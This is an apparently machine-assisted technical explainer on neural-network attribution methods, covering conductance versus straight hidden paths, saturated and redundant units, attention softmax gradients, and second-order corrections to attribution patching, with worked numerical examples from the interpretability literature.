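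Captum and Seldon's Alibi also differ in how they handle skip connections. Both insert interpolated activations into the chosen layer, but Captum runs the rest of the network on the actual input, while Alibi runs it on an array of zeros. This makes no difference if every signal passes through the layer. But suppose the output is H·x, where H = x is the layer to score and the factor x reaches the output through a skip connection. As x goes from 0 to 1, so does the output. Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients holds the skipped factor at 1 and gives H a score of 1, while Alibi holds it at 0 and gives H a score of 0. Layer Conductance increases both factors together and gives H a score of ½, with the other half of the credit going through the skip connection.

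Both libraries can report the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. If a skip connection causes the gap, using more steps won't close it. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the layer carries every signal, since Captum's straight-path score of 1 happens to match the total change in output here. This matters especially for language models, because their attention heads all sit beside a residual stream that bypasses them.

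### Agreement with the input scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the induced curve in the 2019 conference version of their paper. They begin with three axioms about the hidden layer: completeness, linearity and insensitivity. Linearity requires that if G is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of those functions' scores. Insensitivity requires a score of zero for any unit that never affects G.

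Their Theorem 1 shows that any method satisfying these axioms is a path method in the hidden layer or a weighted average of such methods. The path may depend on the input, the baseline and H, but not on G. The proof covers only activations on a bounded grid of whole numbers. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the continuous case of little practical relevance, while Lundstrom and colleagues list a closely related claim about continuous functions as an open question.

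Theorem 1 doesn't determine which path to use, so the conference version adds a fourth axiom, partition consistency. Suppose the inputs and hidden units can be divided into matching groups, where each group of units depends only on its own group of inputs. Partition consistency then requires each group of units to have the same total score as its group of inputs. For example, in a network with separate branches for an image and a caption, if the image pixels account for 70% of the output, the hidden units in the image branch should too.

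Theorem 2 shows that no single path that ignores the lower layers can satisfy partition consistency when integrated gradients supplies the input scores. The proof starts with an H that copies each input into its own hidden unit. The hidden scores must then equal the input scores for every G, which forces the hidden path to be a straight line. A path that ignores H must stay straight when H changes, so one example where a straight line gives the wrong scores completes the proof.

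The example has two inputs and two hidden units:

y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂, G = √y₁ · y₂

As the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the square root undoes the square, so the output is x₁·x₂. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½. Since y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂, partition consistency requires each hidden unit to have a score of ½ too.

Conductance follows the curve (α², α). The gradient with respect to y₁ is y₂/(2√y₁), which equals ½ all along this curve. Multiplying by y₁'s rate of change, 2α, and integrating gives y₁ a score of ½. For y₂, the gradient is √y₁ = α and the rate of change is 1, so its score is also ½.

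The straight hidden path passes through (α, α) instead. There the gradient with respect to y₁ is √α/2, which averages ⅓ along the path, and the gradient with respect to y₂ is √α, which averages ⅔. Both activations change by 1, so these averages are the scores. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but they don't match the input scores.

Dhamdhere and colleagues give ⅔ as the straight-path score for y₁, apparently because they dropped the factor of ½ from the derivative of the square root. With the score of ⅔ for y₂, the total would be 4/3 instead of 1. The error doesn't affect their argument, since the correct score for y₁, ⅓, also differs from ½.

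The straight hidden path in this example corresponds to moving the inputs along the curve (√α, α), so a path can be straight in the input or in the hidden layer, but not both. Theorem 2 supports the straight input path because its standard is the integrated-gradients scores of the inputs. A researcher who isn't interested in input scores has no reason to accept that standard.

Partition consistency also adds little constraint in most networks. After a few layers, a typical hidden unit depends on a large part of the input, and the groups merge. Once only one group is left, the axiom requires only completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call the induced curve arguably the most natural choice, but write that proving it is the only one would need another axiom.

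### Units that double back

On a straight hidden path, every activation moves steadily from its baseline value to its actual value. On the induced curve, an activation can rise and then fall, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

H₁ = 4x(1 − x), H₂ = x, G = H₁·H₂

As x goes from 0 to 1, H₁ rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, much as a neuron might respond to mid-grey but not to black or white. H₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The output is 0 both when x is 0 and when x is 1.

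The gradient with respect to H₁ is H₂ = x, and the rate of change of H₁ is 4 − 8x. Its conductance is

∫₀¹ x(4 − 8x) dx = 2 − 8/3 = −⅔

The conductance of H₂ is ∫₀¹ 4x(1 − x) dx = ⅔, so the scores add up to zero. H₁ gets a negative score because H₂ is larger while H₁ falls than while it rises. The rise contributes 1/6 to H₁'s score, and the fall contributes −5/6. On a straight path through hidden space, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), H₁ stays at 0 and therefore scores 0. H₂ also scores 0, because it is multiplied by H₁.

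Each answer is right for a different question. Conductance describes what happened as the input moved through the intermediate values. But a score of −⅔ would mislead a researcher who wants to know why the output at x = 1 differs from the output at x = 0. The unit has the same activation at both inputs, so replacing its activation with the baseline activation would not change the output.

Credit can even go entirely to the wrong unit. If H₁ and H₂ stay the same but G = H₂ − 1.5·H₁·H₂, the output rises from 0 to 1, and H₂ is the only unit whose activation differs between the endpoints. Yet H₁ has a conductance of 1 and H₂ has 0. Lundstrom and colleagues warn more generally that when only one variable differs between the endpoints, completeness guarantees that it gets the whole change in output only if the path never doubles back.

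Lundstrom and colleagues also required that path methods give no negative scores for a function that never decreases from the baseline to the actual activations. This requirement would rule out H₁'s score of −⅔ in the first example. Every path without reversals from (0, 0) to (0, 1) keeps both H₁ and the output at 0. They nevertheless treat conductance as evidence that paths with reversals are useful.

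Reversals are easy to detect because the Riemann sum already requires each unit's activation at every step. If the absolute changes between steps add up to more than the absolute difference between the endpoints, the activation reversed direction along the path. H₁'s activation changes by a total of 2 but ends where it began. A unit like this needs a closer look before anyone interprets its conductance.

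### Which inputs decide the score

The Riemann sum weights each step's gradient by the change in the unit's activation over that step. A unit whose activation stops changing early therefore gets its score from inputs close to the baseline. Suppose a unit's activation rises steadily until α = 0.2 and then stays constant. With 50 evenly spaced steps, only the first 10 contribute to its conductance, because the gradients for the other 40 are multiplied by zero.

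Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that hidden activations settle early in Inception, an image classifier. They took 30 ImageNet photographs and brightened each from black by multiplying its pixels by α. At each brightness, they measured how far the activations in several layers were from their values on the full photograph. The distances flattened in every layer. In the deepest one, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance to the final activations was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the activations were within about 8 degrees of their final direction. Euclidean distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, flattened too.

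The output settled sooner still, at around α = 0.2 for most of the photographs. Conductance scores with a black baseline therefore mostly reflect how the network responds to very dark pictures. This may be appropriate, since the output rises there and completeness requires the scores to explain the rise. But the scores then provide little information about how the later layers respond near the actual photograph. Evenly spaced steps are also inefficient, because most of them fall where hardly anything changes. Placing more of the steps at low brightness would make better use of the same number of steps.

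Each distance summarises a whole layer, so we can't tell from it whether individual neurons' activations rose and fell along the path. Other networks settle at different points. In one that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the output flattened only from about α = 0.9.

Unlike hidden units, pixels all change at a constant rate along the whole input line, so integrated gradients gives full weight to gradients from the flat part of the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the consequences in three image classifiers, using 2,500 ImageNet images and a baseline of zeros. They split each path where the output had completed 90% of its change and computed pixel scores separately for each part.

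| Network | Average α at the split | Size of late scores relative to early scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 |

The late scores add up to only 10% of the change in output, yet as vectors they are larger than the early scores. This is possible because large positive and negative pixel scores cancel in the sum. In Inception-v3, the full set of pixel scores had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the late scores and 0.63 with the early ones. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels in turn and measured how differently the output responded. The early scores were best at separating important pixels from unimportant ones, followed by the full scores and then the late scores. The early scores also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the image.

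Conductance should suffer less from this problem if the hidden activations barely change late in the path, because the late gradients then get little weight, although small changes can still matter if the gradients are large. Adding up a unit's pieces over all pixels also lets positive and negative pieces cancel. But Miglani and colleagues measured only pixel scores, so this is a prediction. Their advice to plot the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total applies equally to hidden units.

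Internal influence lacks this protection because it leaves out the change in activation. For the neuron whose activation stops changing at α = 0.2, 80% of the weight goes to gradients taken after that point.

### Unnatural inputs and impossible activations

Each method evaluates the network under conditions that may never have occurred in training. Conductance uses interpolated inputs, such as a photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this reasonable for images, since the training data presumably included some dark pictures and a classifier should be robust to changes in brightness. When a photograph of a camera was gradually brightened, the pixels with the largest gradients were on the camera at low brightness, and the area above it became important only at higher brightness.

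The defence is weaker for molecules, where scaling the input produces fractions of atoms and bonds. Sundararajan and colleagues reply that the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers, and that the scaled values stay between 0 and 1. But an output that can be computed for half an atom isn't necessarily informative. They also speculate that scaling up an input switches on the ReLUs one after another, so that the path covers most of the events that contribute to the prediction.

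At least the hidden activations on the induced curve all come from some input. A straight hidden path can pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. Take two neurons that detect opposite things:

H₁ = ReLU(x), H₂ = ReLU(−x), G = H₁·H₂

No input activates both neurons, so the output is always 0. As x goes from −1 to 1, the hidden activations go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). H₂ switches off before H₁ switches on, so the induced curve passes through (0, 0) and both neurons have a conductance of 0. The straight hidden path passes through (½, ½), where both neurons are active, so it gives H₁ a score of ½ and H₂ a score of −½ for an interaction that no input produces.

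Impossible activations aren't always harmful. In the reversal example, the straight hidden path passes through (0, ½), which no input produces, but its score of 0 for H₁ is sensible for comparing the endpoints. Whether impossible activations do harm depends on how G behaves along the path. Completeness can't be used to detect the harm, because both paths satisfy it.

*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a case for straight paths that doesn't depend on the input. The post is about measuring how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next. It argues that the axes used to describe a hidden layer are often arbitrary, because other axes can describe the same activation vector equally well. The axes can be rotated so that one points from the baseline to the actual activations. Only the coordinate on that axis then differs between the endpoints,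 so it should get all the credit. A straight path always meets this requirement, because the other coordinates never change. Conductance can fail it, as it does when H₁ gets −⅔ despite ending where it started.

This is a good argument for the residual stream of a language model, where individual coordinates have no obvious special status. It is less persuasive for a layer of ReLU neurons, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating the axes would mix quantities that the network keeps apart. The requirement also assumes that only the endpoints matter, which is not the case for conductance. Apollo Research sketch a proof that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying all their axioms, but the sketch relies on the cost-sharing theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues found doesn't carry over to neural networks without an extra condition.

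One commenter on the post rejected completeness as a goal and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Another asked why anyone would integrate gradients when ablation, replacing an activation with its baseline value, takes a single forward pass. Apollo Research replied that integration takes less computation when there are many pairs of features to score. With d features in each of two layers, ablation needs about d² forward passes to measure every pair, while integrated gradients needs a number of backward passes proportional to d. Apollo Research defended completeness more tentatively, as a way to keep the scores on a fixed scale.

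Conductance is better for someone who has already scored the pixels or words and wants to know which hidden units that attribution flowed through. It keeps the input and hidden-unit scores consistent and can trace a unit's score back to parts of the input. A straight hidden path is better for comparing two activation vectors or studying the later layers on their own. Researchers who score components of language models use both kinds of interpolation. When the two disagree strongly about a unit, its activations along the induced curve will usually show whether it reversed direction or the straight line passed through activations that the network never produces.

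## Recognising saturated units that score near zero

A hidden unit can score near zero even when the whole output depends on it. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which an input x feeds a single hidden unit, y = 2x, and the output is z = min(y, 1). As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, y goes from 0 to 2. The output reaches 1 halfway along and stays there. Setting y to zero takes the output from 1 back to 0, so y is necessary for the output.

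| Score for y | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | slope of 0 at y = 2, times 2 | 0 |
| Internal influence | slope of 1 for half the path, 0 for the rest | 0.5 |
| Conductance | slope of 1 while y rises from 0 to 1, then 0 | 1 |
| Ablation to zero | min(2, 1) − min(0, 1) | 1 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues print max(y, 1), but their results match min(y, 1). With max, the slope at y = 2 would be 1, and gradient × activation would give 2 instead of 0. The other three results are the same with either formula, so the error is easy to miss.

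Whether y is necessary depends on what replaces it. If the replacement comes from an input of x = 0.75, y drops only to 1.5 and the output stays at 1. Conductance from that baseline is also 0, which is correct for that comparison. A near-zero score is a mistake only if the baseline puts the unit outside the flat region.

Real networks are rarely perfectly flat, but a saturated unit can still score near zero. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth curve f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at x = 1 is 0.034, so gradient × activation accounts for about 3% of the rise.

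For attribution patching, the result also depends on which run supplies the gradient. In the min example, the gradient at y = 2 gives an estimated effect of 0. At the baseline, y = 0, the gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an estimate of 2, twice the true effect. Using the original run, as Kramár does, would therefore miss this unit, and using the altered run, as Nanda does, would overstate its effect.

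### Flat functions after the unit and inside it

In the min example, the flat function comes after the unit. In classifiers, that function is often the final softmax, which turns scores for the possible answers into probabilities. With two possible answers and a probability of 0.99 for one of them, the probability's slope with respect to its score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Every unit in the network then gets a small gradient, however much it contributed. Explaining the score instead of the probability removes this problem but doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that in Inception, where hidden activations flatten too, the scores before the softmax also level off.

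The unit's own activation function can also be flat. Suppose the network's output equals the output of one ReLU neuron, whose weighted sum is −3 on the original input and 2 on another. Patching the second sum into the original run raises the output from 0 to 2. Attribution patching gives an estimate of zero for this effect because it uses the ReLU's slope in the original run, which is zero at −3.

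This error disappears if the researcher scores the neuron after its ReLU. The activation then goes from 0 to 2 and the gradient is 1, which gives the correct estimate of 2. The flat ReLU still blocks gradients to earlier units, so a unit that affects the output only through inactive neurons gets a gradient of zero.

A neuron like this is "necessary" in an unusual sense, because the network's output depends on the neuron staying off. Setting its activation to zero changes nothing, since it is already zero. Only a comparison with an input that turns the neuron on can reveal the dependence.

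### Saturated attention

Attention heads contain their own softmax. For each token, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can read from. Each comparison gives an attention score, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

With only two keys, the weight on the first depends on the gap between the two attention scores:

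weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

At a gap of 7, the weight is 0.9991. If patching a key reverses the gap to −7, the weight falls to 0.0009, a change of about 0.998, and the head redirects almost all of its attention. The slope at a gap of 7 is the product of the two weights, 0.9991 × 0.0009, or about 0.0009. Multiplying it by the change in the gap, 14, gives a linear estimate of about 0.013, which misses almost the whole effect.

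Taking the gradient from the altered run doesn't help, because the slope at −7 is the same. The slope halfway between the two runs doesn't help either, because it is ¼, which gives an estimated change of 3.5 in a weight that can only lie between 0 and 1. The key is necessary for keeping the head's attention where it is, but gradients from either run give it a score near zero.

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its attention score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0009 this is 7, so a patch that raises the score by 3 brings the weight only to about 0.02. Saturation therefore makes a gradient misleading only if the patch raises the score by at least about log(1/α). Many patches may not depend on attention weights at all. In the same paper's measurements, 90% of the effect of patching a whole hidden state remained when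 the attention weights were frozen.

Kramár and colleagues found evidence of this problem for keys and queries in the language model Pythia-12B. Many keys and queries ranked far lower in the ranking estimated by attribution patching than in the true ranking from activation patching, and patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially. Their method AtP* recomputes the softmax for this reason.

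### A measure with no slope at the original input

Scores can also vanish because of the metric used to measure the effect. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from a reference set. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that when the reference is the unmodified run, both the divergence and its gradient are zero at that run. The gradient is zero because the divergence can't be negative, so the unmodified run is its minimum.

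Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and patching a unit changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.51. Attribution patching from the original run still estimates a change of 0 for every unit, including this one.

Units can score near zero even when no function inside the network is flat. The probabilities respond to the patch, but any measure of distance from the original output starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The warning sign is that every unit scores zero, apart from rounding errors. A researcher can switch to a measure whose gradient isn't zero there, such as the difference between the network's scores for two answers, or take gradients elsewhere on the path, as Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG does.

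The two measures also define necessity differently. With KL divergence, a unit is necessary if replacing it changes the output probabilities in any way, but with the difference between two answers' scores, the replacement must change how those answers score relative to each other.

### Redundant units

In all the examples so far, changing one unit was enough to reveal its effect. This fails when another unit can do the same job. A network in Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper is equivalent to

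G = min(h₁ + h₂, 1)

with both units at 1. Their sum is 2, which is past the point where the output flattens, so both gradients are 0. Setting h₁ to zero leaves a sum of 1, and the output doesn't change. The same is true for h₂. Setting both to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each unit ½, because the slope is 1 until both activations reach ½ and 0 after that.

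| Test | One saturated unit: min(h, 1), h = 2 | Redundant pair: min(h₁ + h₂, 1), both 1 | Unused unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 each | 0 |
| Set one unit to zero | drop of 1 | no change | no change |
| Restore one unit, starting with all units at zero | rise of 1 | rise of 1 | no change |
| Set all the units to zero | drop of 1 | drop of 1 | no change |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | ½ each | 0 |

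Saturated, redundant and unused units can all have a zero gradient. Ablating a single unit identifies the saturated one but can't distinguish a redundant unit from an unused one. Restoring a single unit in the baseline run distinguishes them in this example, but would fail for units that work only in combination, such as the two factors of a product.

Whether units count as saturated or redundant also depends on how the researcher divides the network into units. If h₁ and h₂ belong to one filter and the researcher scores the filter as a whole, ablating the filter takes the output to 0, so the redundant pair counts as a single saturated unit.

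Either h₁ or h₂ is sufficient to produce the output, so neither is necessary by itself, and the output is lost only if both are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate. Patching altered activations into the original run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, so it identifies neither unit. Patching original activations into the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, so it identifies both. For an AND gate, the first test identifies both units and the second identifies neither.

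Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the problem to a definition of causation that most patching experiments rely on. According to the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis recognised that an event can cause another even if the second does not depend on it in this way. If two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing only one leaves the effect in place, so a search that removes one component at a time misses both.

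Redundancy can arise inside a single attention head. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) consider three tokens with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher suppresses both tokens' scores, which moves the weight to the third token.

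Their proof that the gradient vanishes uses the derivative of the softmax. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and let gⱼ be the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ is then

∂G/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. Raising one score increases its own weight and lowers the others, so only the differences between tokens matter. With two tokens, the gradient for the first is s₁s₂(g₁ − g₂). This is small if either weight is tiny, which is the saturation in the earlier example with a gap of 7. It is also small if both tokens contribute the same information, even when the weights are equal and nothing is saturated.

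Edin and colleagues found this redundancy in every input they tested, with averages of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. They chose the thresholds for these counts to get a set of cases for plotting, so the counts are a poor measure of how much the problem matters overall. The better evidence is that ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. But they had selected cases with nearly equal gradients, where their theory predicts this result.

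Edin and colleagues illustrate the causal question with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, but it would be absurd to conclude that both are innocent. The example is a good argument for measuring joint effects when assigning responsibility. A score of zero from a single ablation still isn't wrong, since a researcher who plans to remove just one component needs to know that doing so will leave the output intact. Edin and colleagues agree that the choice between single and joint measurements depends on the causal question.

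Other forms of compensation hide only part of an effect. Some language models have backup heads, which become active when a researcher disables the heads that normally do a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head that added 10 to a score would appear to add about 3. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, can also compensate, because removing one component makes the total smaller and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

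### Effects that cancel

A unit can also get a near-zero estimate when its effects on the output through different routes partly cancel. Suppose it adds 10 directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the linear estimate for the later layers is 10% too large, it gives −9.9, and the total estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation between direct and indirect effects as a separate cause of missed components. They highlight three of the neurons for which their correction made the most difference. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation can't explain it.

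### Scores that are too large

Curvature can also inflate a score. For example, max(h − 1, 0) at h = 1.1 gets a score of 1.1 for an effect of 0.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues' example of this fails because its input is just below 1, where the slope is 0 and the score is correctly 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 9.99, the neuron is off and gradient × activation gives the input a score of 0. At 10.01, the neuron outputs only 0.01, but the input scores 10.01 and the bias scores −10. A change of 0.02 in an input could therefore move it from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

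In these examples, the function is flat near the baseline and steep near the actual activation, where the gradient is taken, so the score is too large. In min(y, 1), the flat region is at the actual activation instead, which makes the score too small. Checking only the near-zero scores therefore misses the scores that a flat region has made too large.

Multiplication inflates scores even where there is no flat region. Edin and colleagues give the example of an activation of 3 that feeds both a query and a key. The query is 4 × 3 = 12, the key is 5 × 3 = 15, and their product is 180. Setting the activation to zero removes all 180, but gradient × activation gives 360 because it counts the 180 once through the query and once through the key.

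### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang analyse the error of attribution patching with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there. Write δ for the change in a unit's activation, a′ − a. The true effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the unit's activation, and δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder is everything the first two derivatives leave out.

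They attribute the error mainly to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and less to the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

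The diagnosis is convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its softmax, so nonlinearities that distort the estimate must lie further along. It is less convincing for neurons. Let f be a neuron's activation function, u its weighted sum and h = f(u) its output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the output with respect to u is

(dM/dh) × f″(u) + (d²M/dh²) × f′(u)²

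This formula multiplies local curvature, f″(u), by dM/dh, which varies widely from neuron to neuron. So a low correlation with f″(u) alone doesn't show that the activation function is unimportant.

Zhang and Wang's results suggest that the activation function is an important source of error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before their activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35% and 6%. These measurements differ mainly in whether the patch passes through the activation function, so scoring neurons after this function is a simple way to avoid much of the error.

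### A reliability score

The expansion also provides a warning signal. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of an estimate as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

R is the size of the first omitted term relative to the estimate. The estimate is probably sound when R is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate when R is near 1. Computing R requires a second backward pass but not patching the unit.

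For example, let M = a² and patch a from 3 to 0. The slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18, while the true effect is −9. The second derivative is 2, so the omitted term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9 and R is 9/18 = 0.5. Here R exactly equals the size of the error divided by the size of the estimate, because a quadratic has no terms above second order.

Saturation is harder to recognise, since the derivatives at a flat point contain little information about distant changes. In the attention example with a gap of 7, R is about 7, a clear warning, but the actual error is about 77 times the estimate, so R understates the error elevenfold. For min(y, 1) at y = 2, the estimate and the second derivative are both zero. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite when the estimate is zero, which flags this unit but also every unused one. A high R is therefore a reason to measure the unit's effect directly.

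They tested how well R detects estimates with an error above 50%, using 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher R than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Flagging every estimate with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad ones, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were bad. A researcher using this threshold would recheck about 1,440 estimates to find about 520 bad ones, and would miss about 65.

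This is useful for screening, but the threshold may not carry over between experiments. In another test on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. Detection also depends on the size of the patch. Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by how far the patch moved their activations, and the area under the curve was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest changes. Researchers can calculate the size of a patch in advance, so they know when to be more sceptical of R.

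Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) is an example of a component that attribution patching can miss. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". L4H11 detects that a name has already appeared, which helps the model rule out "John". Zhang and Wang compared all 144 heads over 50 prompts. L4H11 ranked 7th by activation patching, with an effect of 0.765, but 27th by attribution patching, with an effect of 0.174.

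A search that kept the 20 highest-scoring heads would have left it out. Its R of 1.32 was well above the threshold, so it was correctly flagged. The true error was even larger, at 3.4 times the estimate, and adding the second-order term raised the estimate only to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Attribution patching did find the other 19 heads in the true top 20.

### After training has converged

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a more general failure. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets. For each of ten components, he compared attribution patching's estimate with the measured effect of replacing the component's activation with its average. Over five training runs, the correlations were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585, so in three of the five, components with higher estimates tended to have smaller effects.

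The result was no better in Pythia-70m, a language model trained on ordinary text. The correlation across the model's six layers was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.98, but McCann interpolated one component at a time, and the integral along that path equals the ablation effect by definition. The high correlation therefore confirms that the integral was accurate, but it isn't independent evidence about which components matter.

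McCann's explanation is that training brings the loss, the measure of prediction error, close to a minimum, where the gradient is small and noisy, while replacing a whole component raises the loss a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2016 that gradients for important features flatten only after a network has learned those features well.

This explanation needs an extra step, because training minimises the loss with respect to the weights, not the activations. The gradient with respect to activations also becomes small if the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1 on every example. That is plausible for the bracket model, which McCann trained to at least 99.99% accuracy, but much less so for Pythia-70m, because a small language model gives most words in ordinary text a probability well below 1.

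It is also safer to conclude from the negative correlations that the estimates were uninformative than that they were systematically backwards. With only ten components, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about ±0.63, and only one run reached that level. Convergence can't be the whole cause either, because Zhang and Wang found a median error of only 4% for attention heads in the fully trained Pythia-410M. They patched one head at a time, whereas McCann replaced entire layers of Pythia-70m, and such large changes are much more likely to go beyond the range where a single gradient predicts the effect well.

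## Correcting scores for saturation

Attribution patching misestimates a saturated unit's effect because it uses the gradient at only one end of the path. The correction that takes the least compute is to average the gradients at both ends. In the earlier example of min(h, 1), with h going from 0 to 2, the two gradients give estimates of 2 and 0, which average to the true effect of 1.

This works only because the output flattens exactly halfway. If h rises to 10 instead, the end gradients are still 1 and 0, so averaging them gives an estimate of 5, but the output still rises by only 1. Averaging the end gradients is exact when the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path, as it does for a quadratic. It doesn't help when both ends are flat. In the earlier attention example, where a patch moves the gap between two scores from 7 to −7, the average gives 0.013 for a true change of 0.998,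 which is no better than using either gradient alone.

The average can also measure something different from activation patching, because the two gradients come from complete runs on two inputs, and every other unit changes between them too. For the product h₁·h₂, averaging gives each unit ½, as integrated gradients does, but ablating either unit alone lowers the output by 1. More elaborate corrections also differ in whether they estimate the effect of changing one unit alone or move all the units together.

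### Recomputing the attention weights

For saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues avoid the softmax's gradient altogether. Their method AtP* calculates exactly how a patched query or key changes the attention weights, and uses a gradient only for what happens afterwards. For a query, the estimate is

Σₖ (wₖ′ − wₖ) × ∂M/∂wₖ

Here wₖ is the attention weight on token k in the original run, and wₖ′ is the weight after recomputing the softmax with the patched query and the original keys. The gradient comes from the original run. In the example with a gap of 7, suppose the output equals the weight on the first token. Recomputing the softmax lowers that weight by 0.998, so the estimate is −0.998, which is exact.

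Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Keys are harder to handle than queries because changing one key can alter the attention weights at every later token. Computing each change separately would take time cubic in the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a quadratic-time method. In their test on Pythia-12B, this correction produced most of the improvement for attention components. It can't help when a later function is flat, because everything after the attention weights still relies on a single gradient.

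Other methods change the rules of the backward pass and take about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. Zhang and Wang describe one of these, GIM (from Edin and colleagues), as removing the part of the softmax's gradient that makes a score too small when other tokens can compensate. RelP keeps the change in activation but, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, replaces the gradient with a relevance signal whose total stays the same from layer to layer.

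A new rule can reduce one kind of error and increase another. Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6% in one comparison. But its top-5 error, the average error on the five components with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects, was higher than attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is designed to find good circuits of connections, so accuracy on single heads isn't a test of its main purpose. That accuracy does matter to anyone who uses the scores to estimate ablation effects.

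### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the first term that attribution patching leaves out. With δ for the change in activation and H for the Hessian, as before, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

Both terms use derivatives from the original run. Running a second backward pass from the dot product of the gradient and δ gives Hδ without building the full Hessian, which would be enormous. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

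The corrected estimate is exact for a quadratic such as the earlier M = a², but the correction does not change the estimate for min(h, 1) at h = 2. In the attention example, it increases the estimated change from 0.013 to 0.10, which is still only a tenth of the true change.

Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate in the attention example is 0.976, and the true value is 0.998. The bound on the error is proportional to 1/K², while the amount of computation grows in proportion to K.

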